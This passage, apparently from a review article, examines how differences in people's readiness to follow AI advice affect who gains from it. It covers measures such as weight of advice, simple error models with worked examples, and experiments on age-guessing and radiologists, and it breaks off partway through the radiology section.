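# Unequal gains from AI advice when people differ in their willingness to defer

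## What does it mean to defer to an AI adviser, and how is it measured?

An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends an answer or an action while a person keeps the final decision. Suppose an AI adviser recommends that two people with the same savings move the money into a cheaper fund, and only one of them does. That person ends up better off if the recommendation was sound, and the other does if it was poor. A single case like this matters little, but people consult AI systems repeatedly, and some are readier than others to follow the advice. A person's general readiness to follow AI advice, across tasks and occasions, is their deference disposition. The question is who benefits when many people have the same adviser but differ in this disposition.

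A person's gain from AI advice is their result with the adviser minus their result without it, and it can be negative. Two people can have different gains because they differ in baseline ability (how well they do the task alone) or because they handle the advice differently. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to measure what people do with the advice. "Deferring" covers several behaviours, which experiments measure in different ways.

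### Asking, trusting, moving and acting

Outside the laboratory, people usually have to ask for advice before they can follow it. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, gave 200 US adults four events to plan, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat, with a button that brought up advice ChatGPT had written beforehand. Of these participants, 126 asked for the advice all four times and 16 never did. The researchers measured reliance separately, as the textual similarity between the advice and the plan a person submitted. Confidence just before each event predicted both asking and relying. People who rated themselves good planners asked less often, but that rating did not predict how closely they followed the advice. Frequent users of generative AI followed the advice slightly more closely (a correlation of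 0.16) but were no more likely to ask for it. A study that includes only people who asked for advice therefore leaves out some of those least willing to defer.

Trust is what a person believes or reports about an adviser's reliability. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and describes reliance as acting on that party's advice. Either can occur without the other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that a person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without weighing its advice. Someone else may distrust a system and still have to use it. Reliance is therefore better measured by observing what people do than by asking how much they trust the system.

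Even a person who accepts advice may fail to carry it out. In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri studied players of a kitchen-management game who had to fill burger orders after their best cook left. An algorithm advised them to have the server cook twice. The tip had helped in an earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues, where 19% of players who received it reached the best possible result in the final round, against fewer than 1% of the others. But the server cooks slowly, so the tip looked wrong, and only 24–48% of players adopted it, compared with 83–88% for a more intuitive tip from previous players. Some players rejected the algorithm's tip. Others tried to follow it but lost track of how often the server had cooked, or were unsure what counted, like the player who asked, "Does chopping count as cooking?" If we measured deference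 only by final moves, we would count all of these players as refusing the advice.

### Why one decision is not enough

A person's disposition to defer is a tendency, so it can't be measured from a single decision. Someone who follows recommendations 70% of the time in the long run and someone who follows them 40% of the time could both follow any given one. If the decisions are independent, the share the first person follows will typically fall within about 9 percentage points of 70% over 25 decisions, and within about 5 over 100. A single decision also depends on its circumstances, including how hard the question was and how far the advice was from the person's own view.

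Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich (2018), in *Some People Heed Advice Less than Others*, used a more careful measurement. Each of 191 students estimated 100 airline distances between European Union capitals, with advice from the same person each time, and their score was the average over all the trials. This score still measures only readiness to follow one human adviser on one kind of question. To support a claim about a general disposition, researchers need to find the same tendency in the same people on other tasks and on other days.

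### The judge-advisor experiment

Schultze and colleagues used a design that researchers credit to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), the judge-advisor system. It has three steps:

1. The participant, or judge, gives a first estimate alone.
2. The participant sees the adviser's estimate.
3. The participant gives a final estimate, which may be the same as the first. Any payment for accuracy usually depends on this one.

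The first estimate records how well the person does without help, and it fixes the point from which any movement starts. For tasks with numerical answers, the standard measure of that movement is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant has to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph. The first guess is 183 pounds, the advice is 163, and the final guess is 175. The participant has moved 8 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so the weight of advice is (175 − 183) / (163 − 183) = 0.4. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means they adopted it fully.

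The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, which happened in 6.6% of the trials in the airline study. Occasionally people overshoot the advice, which gives a score above 1, or move away from it, which gives a score below 0. Researchers commonly reset these scores to 1 and 0. An average can also hide different habits. Someone who always moves a fifth of the way to the advice gets the same average score as someone who ignores four recommendations out of five and fully adopts the other. For this reason, Schultze and colleagues also recorded whether people moved at all.

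On average, people move less toward advice than they should. The airline students moved about 22% of the way to the advice. Their adviser was a typical performer from the same population, so weighting the two estimates equally would have been more accurate on average. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people and found average weights of 32%, 37% and 48% for advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality.

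Whether a high weight of advice is good depends on the advice. A person who moves 40% of the way towards a badly wrong number gets the same score as one who moves 40% of the way towards an accurate number, so the measure has to be read alongside the accuracy of both estimates.

In everyday use the first estimate is often missing. Students who are still learning a subject, for example, may have no answer of their own before they ask. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, analysed 315 conversations between university students and ChatGPT during quizzes in autumn 2023. They coded whether ChatGPT was correct, whether its reply addressed the question, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was right. This method suits a classroom, but without a first estimate nobody can tell whether a student who followed good advice would have answered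 correctly anyway.

### Right and wrong advice in yes/no tasks

Many decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, are yes-or-no choices, so researchers can't measure how far a person moves toward the advice. Instead, they count how often people accept it, and they need separate counts for right and wrong advice. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. Discernment is the ability to accept right advice more often than wrong advice, which is different from accepting advice often.

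Say an AI adviser is right on 80 cases out of 100. Anna accepts 90% of its recommendations whether they are right or wrong. Ben also accepts 90% of the right ones but only 30% of the wrong ones. In a yes/no task, rejecting a wrong recommendation yields the right answer, so the share of correct final decisions is

q × R + (1 − q) × (1 − W)

where q is the share of advice that is right, R is the acceptance rate for right advice and W is the acceptance rate for wrong advice. Anna gets 72 + 2 = 74 cases right, and Ben gets 72 + 14 = 86. Accepting everything would have given 80, so Anna's few rejections cost her something while Ben's earned him something. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which people judged listings from the German market, uses the same two rates. It also notes that when the advice is fixed in advance, appropriate reliance in a yes/no task is the same thing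 as how well the person and the AI do together.

Acceptance rates still leave one ambiguity, because a person may give the same answer as the AI adviser without having been influenced by it. Raees and Papangelis distinguish the agreement fraction (how often the final decision matches the advice) from the switch fraction (how often people change their first answer after seeing the advice). Neither takes account of whether the advice was right. A stricter approach, which ten of their 22 studies use, looks only at cases where the first answer and the advice disagree:

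| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person gained from the advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person rightly kept their own answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

The field has paid more attention to overreliance, which 13 of the 22 studies measure, than to underreliance, which eight measure.

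When a person and an AI adviser disagree, the person has to judge which of them is more likely to be right, and relies heavily on their own confidence to do so. Calibration is how closely a person's confidence in their answers matches how often those answers are right. Someone who feels 90% sure of answers that are right 60% of the time is poorly calibrated and will tend to keep their mistakes. An underconfident person will tend to give up good answers, so calibration directly affects how much people gain from advice. Access to advice may also disrupt calibration. In the event-planning study, among people who asked for advice, those who were more self-confident wrote slightly less complete plans. The experiment did not assign people to ask, however, so other differences between them may explain this.

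### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known findings on whether people follow machines seem to contradict each other. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between a human forecaster and a statistical model. In the first, 361 participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done. Some first watched the model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus on ten new cases.

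The model forecast more accurately than people in all five studies. Human forecasters made 15–29% more error in the business-student task and 90–97% more in a task about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This held even among people who had seen both the model and the human make forecasts, although 83% of them had seen the model do better. Seeing a human make larger mistakes did not discourage people from choosing the human to a comparable degree.

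The label "algorithm aversion" soon came to mean a general dislike of algorithms, which the experiments had not shown. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that participants who had seen no track record chose the model more often than the human. Their own experiments used the judge-advisor design and gave everybody identical advice under different labels. In the photograph task, all 202 participants received an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164). Those who believed it came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those who believed it came from other people. Participants also gave more weight to advice labelled as algorithmic when they forecast the chart positions of songs and guessed whether one stranger would find another attractive. When Logg, Minson and Moore asked 119 researchers to predict the result of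 the attraction experiment, on average they expected participants to give more weight to advice from people.

Algorithm appreciation weakened when participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among national security professionals who make forecasts as part of their job, who relied less on the algorithm than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. Much of the disagreement between the two papers thus comes from whether the algorithm is compared with another person's judgment or one's own. The algorithms in both papers were also simple statistical models or averages, unlike a chatbot that explains itself in fluent prose.

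Manhui Jin, Zhiyong Yang, Traci Freling and Narayanan Janakiraman, in newer work for the American Marketing Association's *Generative AI* special issue, distinguish studies where people evaluate advice as bystanders from studies where they must decide whether to take it. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, though less so when the decision felt distant from their own lives, while bystanders showed no significant preference between human and AI content. The association's summary for policymakers, *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, gives the example of health plans. People were more likely to adopt a plan that a human recommended, but they rated AI-generated plans just as highly when they did not have to act on them. Asking people what they think of AI advice may therefore overstate how many would follow it. Distance may also help to explain the results of Logg and colleagues,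 since a stranger's weight matters little to the person estimating it, but it would explain only a weaker preference for human advice, not a preference for algorithms.

Most studies in this literature report averages, which reveal little about who gains. *Not all AI is created equal*, a meta-analysis of consumer responses with 76,142 participants, reports an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses to AI and to the alternative follow bell curves with the same spread, about 42% of people would still respond to AI more favourably than the average person responds to the alternative. Responses also varied widely in the photograph experiment. The label shifted the average weight of advice by 0.15, while the standard deviation was 0.37 in the group with the algorithm label and 0.35 in the other. Weights spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a standard deviation of only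 0.29, so many participants must have either mostly ignored the advice or adopted almost all of it.

Each participant there made only one pair of estimates, so some of that spread comes from momentary variation rather than stable differences between people. The airline study averages over 100 trials, which removes most of the momentary variation. Its spread is smaller but still large. With the same adviser and the same questions, a student one standard deviation below the average moved about 8% of the way towards the advice, and one a standard deviation above it moved about 36%.

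## When do differences in deference widen gaps between people?

Whether a higher weight of advice helps a person depends on how accurate the adviser is compared with them, and on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. A simple model of errors shows how these factors combine, and when a difference in deference leaves one person worse off than they would be with no adviser.

### The best weight for a numerical estimate

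Suppose a person estimates a number, sees an AI adviser's estimate and moves a share w of the way towards it, so that w is their weight of advice. The error in their final estimate is

(1 − w) × their own error + w × the AI's error

Let h be the size of the person's typical error and a the size of the AI's, so that h² and a² are their average squared errors. Suppose also that neither guesses too high or too low on average, and that their errors are uncorrelated: the AI is no more likely to guess too high when the person does. The expected squared error of the final estimate is then

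(1 − w)²h² + w²a²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight, h²/(h² + a²). If the person's squared error is three times the adviser's, for example, the best weight is 75%. The person does better with the advice than without it as long as w is below twice the best weight. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the same best weight for human advisers.

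If the AI is at least as accurate as the person, twice the best weight is at least 1, so no weight between 0 and 1 can do harm. Someone who adopts the advice completely ends up with the AI's accuracy. Overreliance on numerical advice therefore leaves people worse off overall only when the AI is less accurate than they are.

Suppose Carl and Dana are equally able, each with a typical error of 20 when working alone, which is a squared error of 400. Carl gives advice a weight of 0.2 and Dana gives it 0.8.

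| AI's typical error | Best weight | Carl's squared error (weight 0.2) | Dana's squared error (weight 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI adviser | – | 400 | 400 |
| 30 | 0.31 | 292 | 592 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 272 | 272 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 260 | 80 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 256 | 16 |

With an accurate adviser (typical error 10), both gain, but Dana gains far more. With a poor one (typical error 30), Carl still gains a little, but Dana does worse than she would alone. Her result depends almost entirely on the adviser, and his hardly does. When the AI is exactly as accurate as they are, the two do equally well, because their weights are equally far from the best one. In general, a person's squared error exceeds the lowest achievable by (h² + a²) times the square of the distance between their weight and the best weight. Two equally able people therefore differ in accuracy only if one person's weight is further from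 the best weight.

Carl's weight of 0.2 would be right if the AI's typical error were 40. With an adviser whose typical error is 10, his caution amounts to greatly underestimating the adviser. Smaller misjudgments add much less error. Bednarik and Schultze analyze the effect of misjudging the ratio of the adviser's squared error to one's own. If Carl thought this ratio was three times as high as it is, he would give the accurate adviser a weight of 0.57 and have a squared error of 106, close to the minimum of 80.

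Real differences in deference are usually smaller than the one between Carl and Dana, but they still matter. If two people with a typical error of 20 gave the accurate adviser the airline students' weights of 8% and 36%, their squared errors would be 339 and 177. People may also give AI forecasts more weight than the students gave their human adviser. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 69 people made 32 forecasts each. The standard weight of advice for a personal AI averaged 0.41, while a weight fitted across all the forecasts, which gives large disagreements more influence, was 0.55. In the example, these weights would give squared errors of 156 and 111, so the predicted gain depends noticeably on which measure is used.

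### When people also differ in ability

Maria is more able than Carl and Dana: her typical error is 12, a squared error of 144. The best weight for her with the accurate adviser is 0.59, compared with 0.8 for someone whose typical error is 20. The gap between her and a less able person depends on which of them defers more:

| Weights given to the accurate adviser | Less able person's squared error | Maria's squared error | Difference | Ratio |
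|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI adviser | 400 | 144 | 256 | 2.8 |
| Both 0.2 | 260 | 96 | 164 | 2.7 |
| Both 0.8 | 80 | 70 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Less able 0.8, Maria 0.2 | 80 | 96 | −16 | 0.8 |
| Less able 0.2, Maria 0.8 | 260 | 70 | 190 | 3.7 |

If both people give the advice the same weight w, the difference between their squared errors is multiplied by (1 − w)², however good or bad the adviser is. A narrower gap is not always an improvement, though. With the poor adviser and a weight of 0.8, the less able person's squared error is 592 and Maria's is 582, but only because the adviser has made both of them much worse.

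If the less able person defers more, they slightly overtake Maria with the accurate adviser but fall much further behind with the poor one, with a squared error of 592 against her 128. If Maria defers more, the accurate adviser reduces the difference between their squared errors from 256 to 190 but raises the ratio from 2.8 to 3.7, so one researcher could correctly report that the adviser narrowed the gap and another that it widened it. The difference between their typical errors barely changes, from 8 to 7.8. Claims about inequality are therefore hard to interpret without both people's results before and after the advice.

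The evidence is mixed on whether less able people defer more. In *Receiving other people's advice*, more knowledgeable people discounted advice more. If that also holds for AI advisers, accurate ones will tend to close gaps between people and poor ones will tend to widen them. However, in *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) looked at experiments in which the same people made decisions with and without AI advice. They found that high and low performers did not differ systematically in how readily they accepted it, even though low performers had more to gain. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, describes a strong team that relied on the AI too little and a weak team that relied on it too much.

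### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

The model so far assumes that the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated. Often they aren't, for example when a doctor and an AI adviser read the same X-ray. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the expected squared error becomes

(1 − w)²h² + w²a² + 2w(1 − w)ρha

and the best weight becomes (h² − ρha)/(h² + a² − 2ρha). For a best weight above zero, advice still helps as long as w is below twice that weight.

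If a person's errors and the AI's have a correlation of 0.5, Carl's squared error with the accurate adviser rises from 260 to 292, and Dana's from 80 to 112. The best weight on the advice rises to 1, which means adopting it fully, because averaging cancels less error when the two estimates share mistakes. With the poor adviser, the best weight falls from 0.31 to 0.14. Dana's squared error is 688 and Carl's is 388, so almost all of his small gain from the advice is gone. If the correlation were above 0.67, the ratio of Carl's typical error to the AI's, any movement towards the advice would make him less accurate.

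*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much a second judgment adds when it is independent of the first. Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has assessed a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it independently, the chance is 83.1%. If the AI merely repeated the doctor's judgment, the chance would still be 6.5%.

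People may not notice this difference. Amin and colleagues model a person who treats the AI's recommendation as independent evidence even when it partly rests on things they already know. If less than half of the AI's information is already known to the person, advice helps however weak the AI is. If more than half is, a weak AI makes the person worse off, and it starts to help only when its precision (one divided by its squared error) passes

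(τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

where τ₀ is the precision of what the person believed before seeing any evidence, τ_H is the precision of their own evidence, and λ is the share of the AI's information they already have. If τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and λ is 0.67, the AI has to be about two-thirds as precise as the person's own evidence before it helps. An expert will usually already know more of what the AI knows than a novice does, so the same weak adviser could harm the expert while helping the novice. At the other extreme, a sufficiently precise AI working alone outperforms a person who keeps blending its advice with their own view in this way, so that person would do better to adopt the advice outright.

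There is some evidence that people mistake agreement for confirmation. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams generally used AI advice well. They failed to adopt right advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and abandoned a right answer for wrong advice in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the rate at which teams failed to adopt right advice rose to 64.5%.

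### Do people really use a steady weight?

In the model, Carl always moves a fifth of the way towards the advice, but many people don't combine estimates this way. Bednarik and Schultze summarise four experiments by Soll and Larrick, in which people chose either their own estimate or the adviser's in close to half of cases and averaged the two in only about a fifth. If Carl reached his average weight of 0.2 by fully adopting one recommendation in five, his squared error with the accurate adviser would be 340, not 260. If Dana adopted four in five, hers would be 160, not 80. Both would do worse because their own errors and the adviser's would no longer partly cancel out. These figures assume that they choose at random. Someone who can tell when the adviser is likely to be right can do much better by choosing.

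Other people have the opposite problem and give advice the same weight when they should vary it. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked participants to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to average their prediction with the algorithm's in the same proportions whether or not they had such information, so they followed the algorithm too closely when they had it and not closely enough when they didn't. This raised their prediction error by 20–61%.

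A person whose readiness to defer is exactly right on average can still lose a good deal of accuracy by giving advice the same weight in every case. Suppose an adviser has a typical error of 10. In half of the cases the person's own typical error is 20, and in the other half inside knowledge cuts it to 5. The best weights on the advice are 0.8 in the first half and 0.2 in the second, which give an average squared error of 50. The best single weight for all cases is 0.68, which gives an average squared error of 68.

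The weight people give advice also varies with how far it is from their own first estimate, and *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* found that this relationship is more complex than researchers had assumed. People who discount advice because it is far from their own view lose most when the adviser is accurate, since a large disagreement then usually means that they are wrong.

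### Accepting often and accepting well

In yes/no tasks, advice can change the outcome only when the person and the AI disagree. This makes the gain from advice easy to calculate:

gain = (share of cases where only the AI is right × acceptance of right advice) − (share where only the person is right × acceptance of wrong advice)

Accepting advice means switching to the AI's answer when it differs from one's own. Suppose only the AI is right in 25% of cases and only the person is right in 10%. Someone who accepts all advice gains 25 − 10 = 15 percentage points in accuracy. Someone who accepts 40% of advice, whether right or wrong, gains 10 − 4 = 6 points. Someone who accepts 80% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice gains 20 − 3 = 17 points.

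If a person accepts right and wrong advice equally often, their gain in accuracy is their acceptance rate multiplied by the difference between the AI's accuracy and their own. Accepting more often therefore helps people who are less accurate than the AI and harms those who are more accurate. Being better at telling right advice from wrong helps both groups.

Berger and colleagues use a version of this formula, and data from their ten experiments allow a rough estimate of the gain in practice. In the experiments, 1,229 people made over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In 21% of cases the AI was right and the person initially wrong, and people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time. In another 13% of cases the AI was wrong and the person initially right, and people kept their own answer 80% of the time. That implies a gain of about 4.5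 points, compared with 8 if they had accepted every recommendation. People showed some discernment, but not enough to make up for how rarely they changed their minds.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. When people tried to detect fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone only 51%, so accepting all of its advice would have raised their accuracy by 36 percentage points. When they judged whether book reviews were positive or negative, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so accepting all of its advice would have lowered their accuracy by 4 points. A highly deferential person would therefore be among those who gained most in the first experiment but would lose accuracy in the second.

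Some changes to an adviser affect how often people accept its advice without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI judged used-car prices from photographs and from technical specifications, then combined the two assessments. By design, it was 75% accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. When participants could see that the assessments agreed, they followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. By the rule above, this would tend to help people who judge car prices correctly less than 75% of the time and harm those who do better.

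Discernment can come from knowing one's own limits as well as from spotting errors in the advice. In a model in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers accept the AI's answer whenever their own chance of being right falls below some cutoff. Their accuracy rises with the cutoff until the cutoff equals the AI's accuracy, then falls. Suppose a worker's chance of being right varies evenly between 50% and 100% across cases, and the AI is right 80% of the time on every case. The worker would be right 75% of the time alone, 80% if they always accepted the AI's answer, and 84% if they accepted it only when their own chance was below 80%. This works only for people who can accurately judge their own chance of being right.

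Differences in how well people tell right advice from wrong can preserve or widen a gap even when the less able person has far more to gain. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, one person is right 60% of the time alone, another is right 80% of the time alone, and all their errors are independent. If the weaker person accepts 40% of advice regardless of its quality, they rise to 68%. If the stronger person accepts 80% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, they rise to 88%. The difference stays at 20 points. The ratio of the stronger person's right answers to the weaker person's falls slightly, from 1.33 to 1.29, but the ratio of the weaker person's wrong answers to the stronger person's rises from 2 to 2.7. If the weaker person accepted slightly less advice, the difference in points would widen too. A gap did widen in a Kenyan trial of an AI business adviser, where stronger entrepreneurs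 gained and weaker ones lost.

### Better advisers change who loses

As AI advisers improve, there are more cases in which only the AI is right and fewer in which only the person is. The table shows the gain, in percentage points, for people who are right 60% of the time on their own and whose errors are independent of the AI's.

| AI's accuracy | Only the AI is right | Only the person is right | Accepts everything | Accepts 40% of all advice | Accepts 80% of right and 30% of wrong advice |
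|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 30% | −10 | −4 | +7 |
| 65% | 26% | 21% | +5 | +2 | +14.5 |
| 80% | 32% | 12% | +20 | +8 | +22 |
| 95% | 38% | 3% | +35 | +14 | +29.5 |

For the person who accepts 40% of all advice, underreliance lowers accuracy by 16 points when the adviser is right 65% of the time and by 23 points when it is right 95% of the time. The loss from overreliance falls from 8 points to 1. The person who accepts everything does worst with the weakest adviser but best with the strongest, because the discerning person still rejects a fifth of the right advice. If acceptance rates stay the same, the person who accepts everything overtakes the discerning person when the AI is right about 84% of the time. Among people who are right 80% of the time alone, the discerning person stays ahead until the AI is right about 93% of the time.

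Accepting all advice takes no discernment, so it does not meet the definition of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis use. It would also leave a person badly exposed if the adviser got worse.

The same thing happens with numerical estimates. If the adviser's typical error fell from 10 to 0, Dana's squared error would fall by 64 and Carl's by only 4. People who already defer get most of the benefit when AI improves, so a fixed difference in deference produces a growing gap in results.

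Results from experiments with weak or deliberately faulty AI therefore can't be applied directly to the strong systems of 2026. An experiment needs some wrong advice to measure overreliance, and researchers often include a lot of it. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed an experiment in which 1,621 people judged the sentiment of reviews or answered logic questions, some of them with AI recommendations and explanations. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. Participants also varied almost as much in how far they deferred as in how good their judgment was. How participants rank in such an experiment therefore depends partly on how often the AI was wrong. With a more accurate adviser, some people who did badly because they deferred would have been among the best.

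Accepting everything a strong system recommends may not be best for everyone. People bring harder questions to better systems, so the error rate on what they actually ask may fall less than the error rate on a fixed test. The table also counts all mistakes equally. If mistakes are ten times as serious in the 3% of cases where only the person is right, the discerning person gains more than twice as much as the person who accepts everything. People also care about more than accuracy. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) points out that checking takes effort, so it can be rational to follow an AI that is somewhat less accurate than oneself. Someone who does so scores lower but saves some work.

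An adviser's quality also depends on how well its confidence matches its correctness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how reliably they were more confident when right than when wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, each 0.1 increase in this reliability raised the accuracy of the person and AI together by about 2 percentage points, relative to the better of the two alone. An adviser whose confidence matches its correctness helps users tell good advice from bad, so their own ability to do so may matter less.

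All of these calculations assume that a person receives a finished recommendation and decides how far to follow it, but conversation works differently. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed data from 667 people who discussed questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with one of two chatbots. Alone, GPT-4o was right 71% of the time and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B only 39%, but this 32-point gap shrank to about six points when people worked with them. People improved even on questions that the chatbot could not answer alone, which is impossible in a model where they can only accept or reject its answer. Such a model also rules out doing worse after receiving correct advice, yet this accounted for most of the remaining cases in which people did worse with GPT-4o.

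## In controlled experiments, who gains most from AI advice?

An accurate adviser can help people who do badly alone the most, but only if they follow its advice. To find out whether they do, an experiment has to measure each person's baseline ability, give AI advice to some people at random, and compare the results. It also has to record many decisions from each person, because otherwise a few lucky answers could be mistaken for skill.

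### Guessing ages from photographs

For *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2024; final version in *Management Science*, 2026), Caplin, Deming and colleagues recruited 732 US residents through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and showed each of them 160 photographs of faces. Half the people in the photographs were 16 to 19 and half were 23 to 26. For each photograph, participants used a slider to give the probability that the person was over 21. Reporting their honest estimates gave them the best chance of a $5 bonus, and they got no feedback during the task.

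The researchers gave 493 participants an AI adviser for 80 of the photographs, while the other 239 worked alone throughout. The adviser was an image-recognition model that showed its estimated probability that the person pictured was over 21. Participants knew it was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best. Everyone judged the remaining 80 photographs alone, and the researchers used these to measure each person's skills. If they had measured skills and gains on the same photographs, a run of bad luck would have made someone look both unskilled without the AI and much improved with it.

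Participants saw the adviser's probability next to the photograph and answered only once, so the experiment measures how much they gained but not how far they moved towards the advice.

Ability in this experiment is the share of photographs a person gets right, where a slider position above 50 counts as "over 21" and exactly 50 counts as half right. Confidence is the probability a person gives to their own answer, so a slider at 20 means 80% confidence that the person is under 21. Calibration compares the averages of the two:

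calibration = −|average confidence − ability|

Someone who is right 65% of the time scores −15 points if their average confidence is 80%, and also if it is 50%. A perfect score is 0. The score measures whether people know how accurate they are overall, not whether they can tell which of their answers are wrong. A person who is 65% confident about every photograph and right about 65% of them gets a perfect score without knowing which ones they got wrong.

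The AI adviser raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. The gains differed by ability and calibration. The researchers' estimates imply these gains, in percentage points, for people one standard deviation below or above the average on each:

| | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Less able | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| More able | 2.7 | 5.4 |

Among equally able people, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 1.4 points more, or 20% of the average gain. Ability mattered more, as people one standard deviation less able gained about 2.2 points more at equal calibration. Less able people who knew their ability was low gained the most, but even those with poor calibration gained more than able people with good calibration.

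Calibration did not predict accuracy among people who never saw the AI, which suggests that it is not just a poor measure of ability, even though its formula contains ability. In their online appendix, Caplin and colleagues corrected for measurement error by repeatedly splitting each person's photographs into random halves. This raised the estimated effect of calibration from 1.4 to 1.8 points. People who did worse on a short reasoning test had also seemed to gain more from the AI, but that difference vanished after the correction. The researchers assigned the AI at random but could not assign calibration, so some other difference between well and poorly calibrated people might still explain part of the result.

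### Why less able people lost part of their gain

Almost 80% of participants were overconfident, and on average their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 10.6 points. Average confidence was therefore about 76%, roughly the same as the AI's accuracy. So the typical participant felt about as accurate as the AI, although the AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone.

Erin is right about 72% of the photographs and Frank about 58%, and both are 76% confident on average. Copying the AI every time would raise Erin's accuracy by 4 points and Frank's by 18, but Frank feels no more need for it than Erin does. Whenever confidence varies less between people than accuracy does, the least able people are the most overconfident. Similarly, less able participants in the experiment tended to be worse calibrated, and the estimates imply a correlation of about 0.4 between ability and calibration.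 According to the table, a less able person who is also poorly calibrated gives up 2.7 of a possible 9.7 points.

Overconfident people lost these points by rejecting good advice. On photographs that the AI judged correctly, people one standard deviation more confident relative to their accuracy gained 2.5 points less. On photographs that it judged wrongly, they seemed to lose 1.9 points less, but this estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) has more direct evidence that confidence makes people resist advice. Across 206 answers by 27 people who had first disagreed with an AI, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer.

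Caplin and colleagues then estimated how much miscalibration affects inequality by comparing the predicted accuracy of people at the 75th and 25th percentiles. The gap was 5.8 points without AI and 3.9 with it, a reduction of 34%. With AI and perfect calibration, it would have been 2.3, a reduction of 61%, so removing miscalibration would nearly double the AI's equalising effect. Perfect calibration without AI would have left the gap at 5.8, since knowing how good you are at guessing ages doesn't make you better at it.

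The 61% is a projection based on the assumption that calibration itself causes the extra gains. Nobody in the experiment became better calibrated. The researchers suggest that short calibration training might help, but they did not test it.

### Radiologists and an AI that beat most of them

Guessing ages needs no training, and experts might use advice differently. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of various abnormalities. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as symptoms and laboratory results. Because most chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers scored the answers against the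 average judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image, but it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists had the AI's predictions, their probabilities were 18% closer to the AI's than without them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Having the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

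Gains and losses from the AI cancelled out on average. The AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that an abnormality was absent. It also helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when it gave an intermediate probability.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues model how a radiologist combines two pieces of evidence. Probabilities are first turned into odds (80% is odds of 4 to 1), and then

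log odds after advice = d × log odds before advice + b × log strength of the AI's evidence

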